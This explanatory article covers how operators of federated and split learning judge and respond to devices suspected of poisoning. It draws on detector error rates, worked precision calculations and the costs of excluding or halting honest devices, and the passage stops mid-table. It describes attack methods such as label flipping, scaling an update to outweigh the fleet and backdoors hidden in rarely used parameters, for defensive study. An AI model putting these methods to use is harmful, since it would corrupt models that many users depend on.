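# Isolate or flag? Responding to a device suspected of poisoning in distributed learning

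## What can an operator do once a device is suspected?

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays in many separate places. Here, "device" means any participant, such as a phone, a car, a drone or a hospital's or bank's server. Each device trains on its own data and passes on only the result. An operator, usually the company or institution that runs a central server, combines the results into a shared model. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that Google used this method for its Gboard mobile keyboard and Apple used it for its "Hey Siri" voice classifier. Health researchers have used it to train a model on brain tumour cases, because no single site had enough of them to train one alone.

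A device that sends corrupted contributions can damage the model for everyone. The operator never sees the training data and has to judge a device largely by what it sends. The operator can isolate a suspected device, stopping it from affecting the system before the suspicion is resolved. The operator can instead flag the device by recording the suspicion and sending the case for analysis or review while the device continues to participate.

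### How a round works

The most common form of distributed learning is federated learning, which proceeds in rounds. The European Union (2025), in its briefing *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, describes the cycle roughly as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to the devices.
2. Each device trains that model on its own data.
3. Each device sends back its new parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or only the change in them. This is the device's update.
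4. The server combines the updates into one new model.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

The standard method for step 4 is a weighted average. If device *k* holds *n_k* of the *n* training examples in the round and returns parameters *w_k*, the new model is the sum of (*n_k* / *n*) × *w_k* over all devices. This formula doesn't check whether *w_k* came from honest training, so the operator has to add any such check.

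An operator's options depend partly on whether it can tell who sent each update. For consumer devices, Avent and colleagues give a typical population of one million to ten billion, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. Servers that train on consumer phones generally keep no device identifiers, and a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, so the operator can discard a bad update but has no practical way to suspend its sender. A group of organisations typically has between 2 and 100 members, nearly all of them always available. A company that owns its devices, or a consortium whose members have signed a contract, can identify a participant and act against it.

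Split learning divides the model between the device and a server. In the basic version, described in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025), the device runs its private data through the first few layers and sends the intermediate output, known as activations, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, compares the prediction with the right answer and sends back a gradient, which the device uses to adjust its own layers. This suits phones and small sensors because the device never has to store or train the full network. The device therefore cannot finish a prediction without the server.

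### What poisoning is

Poisoning is the corruption of the shared model through bad training data or manipulated updates. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data a device learns from but leaves the training process alone. The simplest case is label flipping, such as labeling photographs of cracked insulators "sound". In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update the device sends to the server. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) rates this as the stronger attack because the update need not correspond to any ordinary training. For example, when the server averages updates from 1,000 devices with equal amounts of data, each update counts for a thousandth of the result, but a device that multiplies its change by 1,000 moves the shared model as far as the whole fleet would. For split learning, *Pigeon-SL* (2025)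 lists distorted activations and tampered gradients alongside flipped labels.

It is less clear how much harm bad data alone can do. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, cites work in which averaging dilutes mislabelled data until the attack has little effect. Kuchida (2025), in *Edge Intelligence on Command*, tested this on ten Raspberry Pi computers that jointly learned to classify photographs of rubbish. With clean data, the federated model reached 73.6% accuracy. When Kuchida corrupted between 5% and 30% of the images on one device, for instance by blurring them, accuracy was between 69.4% and 72.9%. With all ten devices poisoned, it fell to between 36.6% and 51.5%. The number of poisoned devices mattered more than the share of bad images on each. This small test suggests that one device with bad data is often a modest problem, but it covered only data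 poisoning, not manipulated updates.

Attacks also differ in their aim. Some make the model worse at everything. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), these attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures, and against federated systems they usually require control of a large percentage of the devices. Other attacks make the model fail only on a few inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had picked. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, so an operator who checks only overall accuracy will find nothing wrong.

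Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST cites the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot by users in less than a day in 2016, mass attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and a case at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None involved federated learning. NIST says the list is short because an attacker needs some control over training, which is hard to get. In federated learning, every device has some of that control by design, so the short list is weak evidence that federated learning is safe.

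### What may lie behind a suspicious update

The following sections use a hypothetical example. A company operates 1,000 drones that photograph power lines and jointly train a camera model to spot damage. Every drone has a known identity, and for simplicity each holds the same amount of data. *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption* covers a similar setting, in which label flipping and noisy data threaten drone swarms that use federated learning for visual awareness.

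Suppose one drone's updates start to look different from the rest. An insider may be sabotaging the model, or an outsider may have hijacked the drone's software. The drone may also be faulty. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026), in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, point out that software bugs, communication problems and wrong settings can all make a participant send wrong results without malice. Or the drone may be working properly but have spent the month on a stretch of coast where salt has corroded the pylons, so its pictures, and therefore its updates, differ from those of the other drones. Researchers call this uneven or "non-IID" data, and it is normal in distributed learning.

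The server cannot easily tell these explanations apart. The attacker imagined in Kuchida's thesis smears or blocks a camera lens, and mud can have the same effect. Kuchida's detection method monitors each device's processor load and other running statistics, but the thesis warns that failing hardware or ordinary background tasks can produce the same signs as poisoning. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* notes the opposite problem, that harmful updates can keep plausible values and directions and need not stand out as outliers. Detectors therefore flag some honest devices and miss some poisoned ones, at rates that depend heavily on the setting.

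What the operator should do depends on the cause. A dirty lens needs cleaning. A hijacked drone may be dangerous in the air, whatever it sends to the server. The company has the most to lose from shutting out the drone on the coast, because its pictures show a kind of damage that the model has rarely seen.

### The available responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | What happens to the device's updates | What happens to the device's own work |
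|---|---|---|
| Log the anomaly | They count in full | It continues |
| Flag for performance analysis | They count in full | It continues |
| Reduce the update's weight | They count for less | It continues |
| Exclude for a round | The server discards one update | It continues |
| Suspend | The server discards all updates until reinstatement | It continues |
| Halt the device | They stop only if the operator also excludes the device | It stops |
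| Remove for good | The server accepts no more | The operator decides separately |

Logging a suspected device requires no further action, but flagging it starts a performance analysis, which is a closer examination of the device, its updates and their effect on the model. Someone must then decide what to do. During this process, the flagged device has as much influence on the model as any other.

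Reducing a device's weight shrinks its share in the average. The European Union's briefing describes a server that requests statistics about each local data set and gives more weight to the contributions that look more valuable. An operator can likewise reduce the weight of a suspected device, which limits the harm if the suspicion is right and keeps some of the device's contribution if it is wrong.

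Isolation begins with excluding a device's update for one round, which software often does with no human involved. NIST explains that most aggregation rules developed against manipulated updates are designed to identify the malicious ones and leave them out of the average, although determined attackers can shape their updates to get past such rules. After a one-round exclusion, the device starts the next round on the same terms as the others. A suspension is a provisional judgement against the device that lasts until somebody decides it may return, and what evidence that requires also has to be settled.

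Excluding a device also leaves its earlier contributions in the shared model. NIST reports that most backdoors fade if the compromised devices do not take part regularly, but attackers can make a backdoor last longer by placing it in parameters that the model rarely uses. Excluding a device late therefore still helps, but the operator may also have to repair the model or go back to an earlier version.

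### Excluding a device and halting it

The last two columns of the table can vary independently, though they are easily confused when people talk about "isolating" a device. Exclusion keeps a device's updates out of the shared model, while a halt stops the device's own operation. A drone that the server has barred from training can go on inspecting power lines with its camera and the last model it received. A grounded drone could still train on last week's pictures while it sits on its charger, so grounding it without also excluding it doesn't make the shared model any safer.

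Research on failures provides evidence that a device can keep working without taking part in training. Stricker and colleagues observe that a participant with a broken network link cannot send results to the server but can still perform its own operations. In their tests, a participant that had missed most of the training could still use the shared model, though with lower performance. The drop was smaller when others in the group held similar data. An excluded device is in much the same position as a failed one, since in both cases the model continues to develop without its data.

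The two measures also protect against different harms. Excluding a drone from training stops it from corrupting the model that the other 999 rely on, and grounding it adds nothing to that protection. But only grounding the drone, or having a person check its work, guards against the drone itself misreading a cracked insulator or flying somewhere it should not. If a backdoor has already reached the shared model, every drone that has downloaded the model has the backdoor too, so grounding the suspect leaves the rest exposed.

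Split learning makes it harder to exclude a device from training without also stopping its predictions. The server holds the later layers of the model, so the device can't make predictions if an operator cuts the connection. To keep predictions available, the server must continue answering the device's requests without using them to update the model.

### A thousand drones, or ten hospitals

If the drone company excludes one device, it loses a thousandth of its training data. Ordinary dropouts can remove far more, since Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the participants in a round to fail or drop out in systems built on consumer devices, and 5% of the company's fleet would be 50 drones. The model will hardly change unless the excluded drone has recorded something rare. Halting the drone is more disruptive, because the company loses a working aircraft and has to get those power lines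 inspected another way.

Suppose ten hospitals jointly train a diagnostic model. If they hold equal shares of the data, excluding one removes a tenth of the total, and no substitute is available. Stricker and colleagues simulated the loss of a participant in groups of four to eight, using images, tables and readings from solar power stations. The model got worse where the data were highly uneven, especially when the missing participant was the only one with a certain class of examples. When that participant's data were also missing from the testing, the model's scores were too high. A consortium that excludes a hospital and then sees accuracy rise may therefore conclude that the hospital was poisoning the model, when in fact the hardest cases were no longer in the test. A halt here means that the hospital's doctors stop using the model, which affects patients directly.

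So the same suspicion can justify quite different measures in the two settings, and even within one setting the operator has seven to choose from. Which should the operator choose, on what evidence, and who should decide?

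## How reliable is the suspicion?

An operator's evidence against a device comes from the updates it sends and the way it runs while it trains. Two rates describe how well a detector uses this evidence. The detection rate is the share of poisoned devices that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest devices that it flags. These rates alone don't determine how likely a flagged device is to be poisoned, because that also depends on how many of the devices are poisoned.

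### Evidence from the update

A server can compare an update with others from the same round or with earlier updates from the same device. Most detectors start by comparing updates from the same round. They treat each update as a vector with one coordinate per model parameter and compare the vectors' directions, usually by cosine distance. For two updates *a* and *b*, this is 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). It is 0 when both push the model in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The detector then looks for a large group of similar updates and flags any update outside it.

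*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach so that it catches fewer honest devices. Backdoors tend to sit in a few layers of a neural network, so comparing whole updates hides the signal among millions of clean parameters. In each round, the server therefore computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of devices for each layer and keeps the five layers with the largest averages. It then groups the devices using only those layers. The largest group, which must contain more than half of the devices, becomes the trusted set, and the rest become suspects.

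The next stage tries to rescue honest suspects. The server scores how each device's parameters depart from the average model, relative to the direction of training, and keeps a running mean of that score over all rounds. Earlier scores can therefore help an honest device that becomes a suspect after one odd round. The server returns suspects to the trusted set if their mean score is below a cutoff, and treats trusted devices with outlying scores as suspects. (The paper describes a high score as typical of honest devices, yet its algorithm rescues the low scorers, so the published code is worth checking before rebuilding the method.) Rescued devices count at 70% of normal weight. For the remaining suspects, the server replaces the five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted device and counts the result at 30%. The rescue step added more to the model's accuracy than any other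 component, 1.56 percentage points.

Abacha and colleagues tested the method over 100 rounds on 20 simulated devices, four of them poisoned. Each poisoned device put a trigger into 30% of its images. The images came from four standard collections, each spread unevenly over the devices: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The tests covered three attacks. In the first, every poisoned device used the whole trigger. In the second, the poisoned devices split the trigger between them. The third, Neurotoxin, hid the backdoor in parameters that honest devices rarely change. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over the twelve combinations of data and attack.

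| Defence | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 98.8–100% | 1.1–9.1% |
| FLAME | 99.8–100% | 31.4–32.0% |
| Snowball | 99.8–100% | 87.6–87.7% |
| FedGrad | 1.0–100% | 43.1–100% |
| AlignIns | 29.7–100% | 6.2–58.0% |
| FoolsGold | 28.7–99.8% | 1.0–42.1% |
| FLShield | 6.2–99.0% | 1.0–9.3% |
| SPMC | 1.0% | 1.0–7.2% |

FLAME, the nearest competing method that also stopped the backdoors consistently, flagged about five of the 16 honest devices in a typical round. Snowball flagged 14. SPMC rarely flagged any device, so it rarely flagged honest ones. The rates for FLAME and Snowball barely change across collections and attacks, which suggests that these methods reject about the same number of devices in every round, regardless of what the devices send. If so, they would flag honest devices even in a fleet with no attacker.

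FedSurrogate's false-positive rate varies more than the table shows. When the attacker poisoned only the layers that carry the backdoor, false positives on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%. The rate also depends on the cap on the rescue cutoff. When Abacha and colleagues raised that cap from 0.1 to 0.4, false positives fell from 24.7% to 3.7%, while detection was 99.8% at both settings. The 3.7% does not match the 5.2% to 9.1% in their main comparison on the same images. They could choose the best setting because they knew which devices they had poisoned, but the drone company doesn't know which devices in its fleet are poisoned.

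### Why uneven data makes honest devices look poisoned

An update points towards whatever reduces the error on the device's own data. A poisoned update stands apart when all devices hold similar data, because the honest updates cluster tightly. When the data differ, the honest updates spread out, and a poisoned update may lie well inside the spread while the honest update from a drone that has photographed only corroded pylons lies at its edge.

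*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 devices, one of them poisoned, with ten taking part in each round. The poisoned device's updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest devices, and their direction was not unusual. Some honest devices had far more extreme data. The larger and more variable an honest device's updates were, the more often the detector misjudged it, so the errors fell repeatedly on the same devices.

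In tests on CIFAR-100, detection became much less reliable as the devices' data became more uneven. Researchers usually control this unevenness with α, a parameter of the Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller α makes each device's mix of classes more lopsided. FLAME detected the poisoned device 97% of the time at α = 0.9 but only 5% of the time at α = 0.3, while its false positive rate rose from 22.6% to 32.8%. The detection rate of Multi-Krum, an older method, fell from 98% to 2%. With one poisoned and nine honest devices in a round, FLAME's rates mean that it rejected about three devices per round at both settings. These were usually the attacker and two honest devices at α = 0.9, and nearly always three honest devices at α = 0.3.

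Some detectors do not compare updates with each other. In the method that Li and colleagues propose, the server plants a harmless backdoor, called a watermark, in the model before sending it out. Training another backdoor into the model tends to overwrite the watermark, while ordinary training mostly preserves it, so the server flags any device that returns a model without it. Across three image collections and three levels of data unevenness, the method detected 98% to 100% of poisoned updates, with false positive rates of 1.6% to 9.6%. BackdoorIndicator, an earlier method that also plants a signal, had false positive rates of 23% to 58%. On CIFAR-10, the new method's false positive rate still rose from 3.9% to 9.6% as the data became more uneven (lower α), and honest devices with very lopsided data were the most likely to lose the watermark.

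*GShield* (2025) instead has the server learn a statistical profile of honest updates, including their normal variety, and judge each device against that profile. This should help if the profile has room for rare but honest data, but the only drone photographing salt damage may still fall outside it.

The lowest recent false positive rate comes from *FedEDAuth* (2026), a method for a federated system that detects counterfeit computer chips. With 50 devices, five of them poisoned, it flagged no honest device in any trial. *FedEDAuth* cautions that more uneven data could narrow the gap between honest and poisoned devices. The test also used few devices. One trial with 45 honest devices and no errors is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 6%, and repeated trials add little if the devices and their data stay the same. At 6%, the method would wrongly flag about 60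 drones in a fleet of 1,000.

### Evidence from how the device runs

The second source of suspicion is the device's hardware rather than its update. Kuchida started from the idea that bad data make training harder and that the extra work affects the hardware measurably. In a preliminary trial on one Raspberry Pi, covering part of the picture in 20% of the training images raised the device's temperature by 5.3°C on average. Poisoning also lengthened training by 18% to 22%, depending on the type of poisoning.

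The main experiment used the ten Raspberry Pis and the photographs of rubbish already described. Kuchida poisoned the images in four ways: blurring them, covering part of them with a bright patch, giving them wrong labels, and hiding a short text message in the lowest-order bits of the pixels (steganography). The poison affected 5% to 30% of the images on one, four, seven or all ten devices. Accuracy across all four kinds of poison and all shares of bad images was as follows.

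| Poisoned devices | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| 1 of 10 | 69.4–72.9% | 44.9–56.9% |
| 4 of 10 | 59.3–68.1% | 31.6–52.5% |
| 7 of 10 | 43.1–60.3% | 33.3–49.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 36.6–51.5% | 31.4–45.7% |

Federated accuracy fell by 22 points when all ten devices had messages hidden in the lowest bits of the pixels in 5% of their images, and raising the share to 30% made almost no further difference. This is hard to explain, because such messages are practically invisible and leave the labels correct. Something other than the poison may have differed between the clean and the poisoned sessions. If so, a detector could learn to recognise that difference instead of the poison.

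To turn running statistics into a warning, Kuchida defined the Device Change Point Index:

1. A monitoring program logs processor use, memory, temperature and disk activity while the device trains.
2. An algorithm called PELT finds the change points, the moments at which the level or variability of these readings shifts.
3. The number of change points divided by the training time gives a rate, *C*.
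4. The operator measures the same rate during an idle hour (*C_idle*) and during ten rounds of training on clean data (*C_clean*). The threshold is *T* = |*C_idle* − *C_clean*|.
5. The device's index is |*C* − *T*|. An index above *T* counts as suspicious.

The rule flags a healthy device whenever its idle rate is more than half its clean training rate. Suppose a device shows 2 changes an hour when idle and 10 in clean training. Then *T* is 8, the index during normal training is |10 − 8| = 2, and the rule does not flag the device until it passes 16 changes an hour. If the same device shows 6 changes an hour when idle, *T* is 4 and the index during normal training is 6, so the rule flags it even though it is healthy. The rule therefore suits machines that are quiet when they are not training.

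For the main test, Kuchida used the index to train two standard classifiers on labelled examples to tell poisoned from clean. Each example was one device in one round, and there were about 120,000 examples for federated learning and 40,000 for split learning. With the index alone, the classifiers were right 75% to 77% of the time in federated learning and 78% to 81% in split learning. The best result was 87%, in federated learning, when the classifier also used the change-point rate and the shared model's accuracy and loss (its average error).

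Two features of this test probably make 87% too optimistic. First, the shared model's accuracy and loss are the same for every device in a round, so they can indicate that a session contains many poisoned devices but not which of the ten is poisoned. In such a session, "poisoned" is usually the right answer. Second, Kuchida split the examples 80:20 into training and test sets and describes no step that kept each device or training session in only one set. If rounds from one session fell in both, the classifier could score well by recognising the session or the machine, and the result would be weak evidence of how it performs on a device it has never seen.

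In one trial, Kuchida poisoned seven of the ten devices by blurring 30% of their images and averaged each device's index over 20 rounds. The poisoned devices' averages were no higher than those of the clean devices, so a simple threshold on the average would have missed them. The variance of their index from round to round was about 15% greater, but an operator can measure a difference that small only after many rounds.

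Other activity on the device can also obscure the signal. Kuchida ran up to 12 extra processes on the Raspberry Pis, each using about a tenth of a processor core, and still found a significant difference between poisoned and clean devices, although the results for wrong labels were less consistent. But this load was steady and artificial, and the thesis's warning about ordinary background tasks applies most to multi-purpose devices such as smartphones. The signal should be clearer on a drone that trains while charging than on one that trains in flight.

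The method also assumes that the attacker can corrupt the data but cannot tamper with the monitoring. An outsider who has hijacked the drone's software could report a normal-looking processor load. An attacker who trains normally and then alters the finished update would leave little trace in the runtime statistics.

Suspicion is also harder to judge in a mixed fleet, because what is normal for one kind of device is unusual for another. *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* (Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports on a detector trained to find abnormal activity in industrial and medical devices, not poisoning of a shared model. The detector found 99.3% of the anomalies when trained on all the data in one place, but 53.0% when trained by federated learning, and only 29.0% among the medical devices. The federated detector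 still ranked abnormal behaviour above normal behaviour almost perfectly, but the fixed cutoff of 0.5 no longer suited its scores. An operator with several types of device should therefore check the cutoff separately for each type.

### The first rounds

Evidence is weakest when training begins. The shared model is changing quickly, and honest devices have no record yet, so a detector that compares a device with its own past has almost nothing to use. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, studied how long a server should only watch devices before acting. Their server kept a small test set, checked whether each device's model made fewer errors on it from round to round, and removed devices that showed no improvement.

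The experiments used ten devices and two image collections, and started detection at once, after 10 rounds or after 40. The attackers either poisoned throughout, behaved honestly at first and poisoned later, or switched between the two at random. Waiting 10 rounds gave a more accurate model than starting at once in five of the six combinations of image collection and attacker behaviour, and an equally accurate one in the sixth. Waiting 40 rounds was worse than waiting 10 in five of the six. On the handwritten digits with constant attackers, detection from the start was worse than no defence. Accuracy after 58 rounds was 72% with detection from the start, 75% with no defence, 82% with a delay of 10 rounds and 78% with a delay of 40.

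Al Mallah and colleagues expect the right monitoring period to vary with the model, the attack and the defence, so ten rounds is not a general rule. Their attackers used the crude method of sending random numbers, and every device had a copy of the same training data. With uneven data, the server would probably need longer to learn what is normal for each device. An attacker who behaves well until the monitoring period ends will also have a clean record. If a drone was already poisoned when the company measured its baseline, that baseline will include the effects of the poison.

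### How many flagged devices are really poisoned?

Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 drones are poisoned, and its detector catches 95% of poisoned devices with a false positive rate of 10%. In one round it flags 9.5 poisoned drones on average (95% of 10) and 99 honest ones (10% of 990). Precision, the share of flagged devices that are poisoned, is 9.5 / 108.5, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of poisoned devices, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, precision is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

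| Poisoned drones | Detection rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 95% | 31% | 9.5 | 307 | 3% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 95% | 10% | 190 | 80 | 70% |

The last row uses the share of poisoned devices in the FedSurrogate tests, which is one in five. About 70% of the detector's flags are correct at that share, but only about 9% are correct when one drone in a hundred is poisoned. A low share is more realistic for most fleets. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, note that earlier attacks needed 20% to 50% of devices to be malicious, and argue that a small percentage fits practice better because breaking into devices is costly. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) gives the example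 of Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach a 25% share. A company fleet may be an exception, since the same break-in can work on every drone that runs identical software. In most months, though, probably no drones are poisoned, in which case every flag is false.

One remedy is to wait for repeated flags. If the company acts only when the detector flags a drone three rounds in a row, and errors are independent between rounds, it will act on an average of 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 8.6 poisoned drones and 990 × 0.1³ ≈ 1.0 honest one. Precision rises to about 90%. If the false positive rate is 31% instead of 10%, precision rises to about 23%.

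But the errors are not independent. The drone on the salty coast sends unusual updates this week for the same reason as last week, and the simulations by Li and colleagues show the same honest devices coming under suspicion repeatedly. Suppose that 90 honest drones have unusual data and the detector flags each of them in 90% of rounds, while it flags each of the other 900 honest drones in only 2%. The detector still makes 99 false flags per round, which is 10% of the honest drones. After three rounds in a row, about 66 honest drones remain under suspicion alongside the 8.6 poisoned ones, and precision is about 12% instead of 90%. Repetition removes accidental errors but not those caused by a device's data. FedSurrogate's running score has the same limit, since it can clear a device that had one unusual round more easily than one whose data are always unusual.

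A different kind of evidence can help more than another round of the same kind. If a runtime monitor caught 87% of poisoned drones and wrongly flagged 13% of honest ones, and its errors were independent of the update detector's, then requiring both flags in a single round would leave 8.3 poisoned and 12.9 honest drones flagged, a precision of about 39%. That independence needs testing, however. Kuchida gave all ten devices the same mix of images, so the thesis doesn't show whether unusual data also change how a device runs.

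### From simulated attacks to a real fleet

All these error rates come from experiments in which researchers chose the attack, the share of attackers and the unevenness of the data. Changing those choices can reverse a result. On CIFAR-100, Abacha and colleagues found that FoolsGold detected between 77% and 99.8% of poisoned devices, while Li and colleagues found that it detected none. FoolsGold looks for several devices that send suspiciously similar updates, and the first experiment had four attackers while the second had only one.

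Mistakes in the software add to the uncertainty. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) re-examined published backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning and found widely differing settings, with α from 0.2 to 0.9, as well as programming errors. The code for one attack miscalculated a distance used by the defence DeepSight, which made DeepSight look much worse at spotting malicious updates than it is. Another attack relied on pixel values that a real image cannot have, and it became far less effective once they corrected this.

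Attacks also work differently in deployed systems, where the server picks devices at random and an attacker cannot count on taking part when it wants to. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 100 devices, ten of them chosen per round, an attacker would have to control 71 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. When they recreated well-known attacks under practical conditions, many became unstable or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Detection rates measured against constant, strong attacks may therefore be a poor guide to detecting weak or occasional ones, which give the server fewer poisoned updates to judge.

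Field data that could settle the matter are scarce. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only three came with a defence against poisoning. The drone company can, however, estimate the false positive rate itself by running the detector for a trial period without acting on its flags. If nearly all the drones are honest, the share flagged will be close to that rate. In the example above, the share would be 10.9%, against a true rate of 10%. The detection rate is harder to measure, because the company would have to poison some of its own drones in a separate test and count how many the detector finds.

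## What does each mistake cost?

Detectors make mistakes, so an operator will sometimes isolate an honest device and sometimes leave a poisoned one running. When an honest device is excluded, the shared model loses some data, and when one is halted, its owner loses the device's work. A poisoned device that keeps running corrupts a model that every other device then downloads. The operator can repair part of this damage afterwards, and how long it can wait before acting depends largely on how well that repair works.

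### Excluding an honest device

Losing one honest device usually does little harm to the model as a whole. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10 or 20 devices, four or nine of which planted a backdoor. They then removed one honest device, as a mistaken detector would, and left the attackers in. They also went beyond exclusion by erasing the parts of the model that diverged most towards that device, then trained for another two to five rounds.

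| Setting | Accuracy on the common test images | Accuracy on the removed device's images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 devices, even data | 76% before, 76% after | 99% before, 86% after |
| 20 devices, even data | 75% before, 74% after | 98% before, 83% after |
| 10 devices, uneven data | 75% before, 74% after | 91% before, 80% after |
| 20 devices, uneven data | 75% before, 73% after | 87% before, 82% after |

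Overall accuracy fell by at most two points, but accuracy on the removed device's own images fell by 5 to 15 points. Part of the second drop is lost memorisation, since the model had trained on those images. Even after the removal, the model classified them better than the test images, so the loss on new images from the same device is probably smaller. But the data in this test were only moderately uneven (α = 1), and the loss is larger when only the removed device has examples of a certain class, as Stricker and colleagues found.

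Such a loss can barely change overall accuracy. Suppose that 20 of the company's 1,000 drones fly along the coast and hold all the fleet's pictures of salt damage, and that the detector flags 18 of them because their updates look unusual. If the company excludes every flagged drone, it loses 1.8% of the fleet's data but 90% of the pictures of salt damage. If salt damage appears in 2% of the test pictures, a model that misreads all of them loses only two points of overall accuracy. The company would have to measure accuracy separately for coastal lines to notice the problem.

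A stricter detector removes more honest devices, and *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) gives figures for this. The scheme, also called MURIM, rewards devices for taking part and drops those with a low reliability score. The score is the probability that a device's speed matches the computing power it reported, multiplied by the probability that its contribution lies within the group's normal range. The second probability is a test for outliers, much like a poisoning detector, although the simulations did not include poisoners. They used 100 devices, ten of them "liars" that misreported their resources or privacy settings.

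When the devices held similar data, every threshold removed all ten malicious devices and no honest ones. When the data was uneven, the operator had to choose between removing every malicious device and keeping every honest one. The table shows selected thresholds for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for census records used to predict income (ADULT).

| Uneven data set | Threshold | Honest devices dropped (of 90) | Liars left (of 10) | Accuracy |
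|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0 | 1.6 | 60.4% |
| MNIST | 0.07 | 0 | 1.0 | 58.1% |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 63.4% |
| MNIST | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0 | 57.7% |
| ADULT | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| ADULT | 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| ADULT | 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63.1% |
| ADULT | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 58.9% |

Madabushi and colleagues conclude that overly strict thresholds lower accuracy because they drop honest devices. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. The best result on ADULT came at a threshold that removed 7.6 honest devices. With even data, accuracy on ADULT varied between 67.7% and 74.9% even though every threshold removed the same number of devices, so random variation could easily hide the effect of losing a few devices. The counts of dropped devices are more informative. On ADULT, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 removed the last 1.4 liars but also 5.1 honest devices.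 Raising it further to 0.30 removed another 4.9 honest devices, with no liars left to remove.

### Robustness against fairness

The honest devices that a detector drops are mostly those with rare data, so exclusion does the most harm to the people or places that the model already serves worst. Another component of MURIM, the Subspace Leverage Equalizer, gives rare updates more weight. Let *u_i* be the direction of device *i*'s update, scaled to length 1, and let *U* be the matrix whose rows are these directions. The device's score is *u_i*ᵀ(*U*ᵀ*U* + λ*I*)⁻¹*u_i*, where λ is a small constant and *I* is the identity matrix, and its weight in the average is its share of the total score. The score is higher when fewer devices share the direction.

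A detector that compares updates with each other excludes an update for the same rare direction. The coastal drone's update would gain influence under the fairness rule and lose all of it under the detector. The same would happen to a lone attacker's update, so neither rule distinguishes the drone from an attacker. To be both fair and safe, the operator needs other evidence about the device, such as what its camera recorded.

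### Why small groups lose more

A consortium of ten hospitals loses a tenth of its data with each member it excludes. If a detector has a false positive rate of 10% and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of ten honest hospitals in a given round is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Excluding every flagged member would therefore leave the consortium incomplete in most rounds.

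Wrongly excluding honest devices also raises the attackers' share of those that remain. Most detectors rely on an honest majority, and Romandini and colleagues chose their test so that removing an honest device would not produce an even split, which they say would completely disrupt training. If four of ten members are poisoned and the operator wrongly excludes two honest ones, four honest and four poisoned members remain. The effect is small in the drone fleet, where excluding 99 honest drones raises the share of the ten poisoned ones from 1.0% to 1.1%.

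### Halting a device that does physical work

Halting a device by mistake interrupts whatever it was doing, and stopping can itself be dangerous. A drone in flight has to land somewhere safe before it switches off. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the people in it and behind it. An infusion pump that stops in the middle of a dose may harm the patient more than a slightly worse model would.

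Industrial equipment raises the same problem. NIST's guide to securing it, SP 800-82, says that many industrial processes run continuously, that unexpected outages are unacceptable, and that operators often have to plan a stop days or weeks ahead. If a controller regulates the pressure in a vessel, the pressure still has to be regulated while someone investigates the controller. A safer first step is to cut the device's connection to the training server and keep it running on an earlier model, or under manual control, until staff can stop the process in an orderly way.

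The harm from halting a device therefore depends on what can take over its work. The drone company can send another aircraft, and a doctor can usually read a scan without the model. When nothing can replace the device, halting it makes sense only if its behaviour is more dangerous than its absence.

Often the danger lies in the shared model rather than in the suspected device. *FedTrident* (2026) is a defence for cars that jointly learn to recognise road conditions from camera images. Its algorithm bars suspected cars from training and repairs the shared model, but has no step that stops a car from driving. Stopping a suspected car, like grounding a drone, would leave the corrupted model running in all the others.

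### Leaving a poisoned device running

*FedTrident* measures how much harm such a model can do by simulating 100 cars, 30 of them poisoned, with 20 cars taking part in each of 60 rounds. The poisoned cars relabelled a dangerous road condition as a safe one. The results below are for one standard network (ResNet-18) with plain averaging and no defence.

| Label changed by the attackers | Dangerous condition mistaken for the safe one | Overall accuracy |
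|---|---|---|
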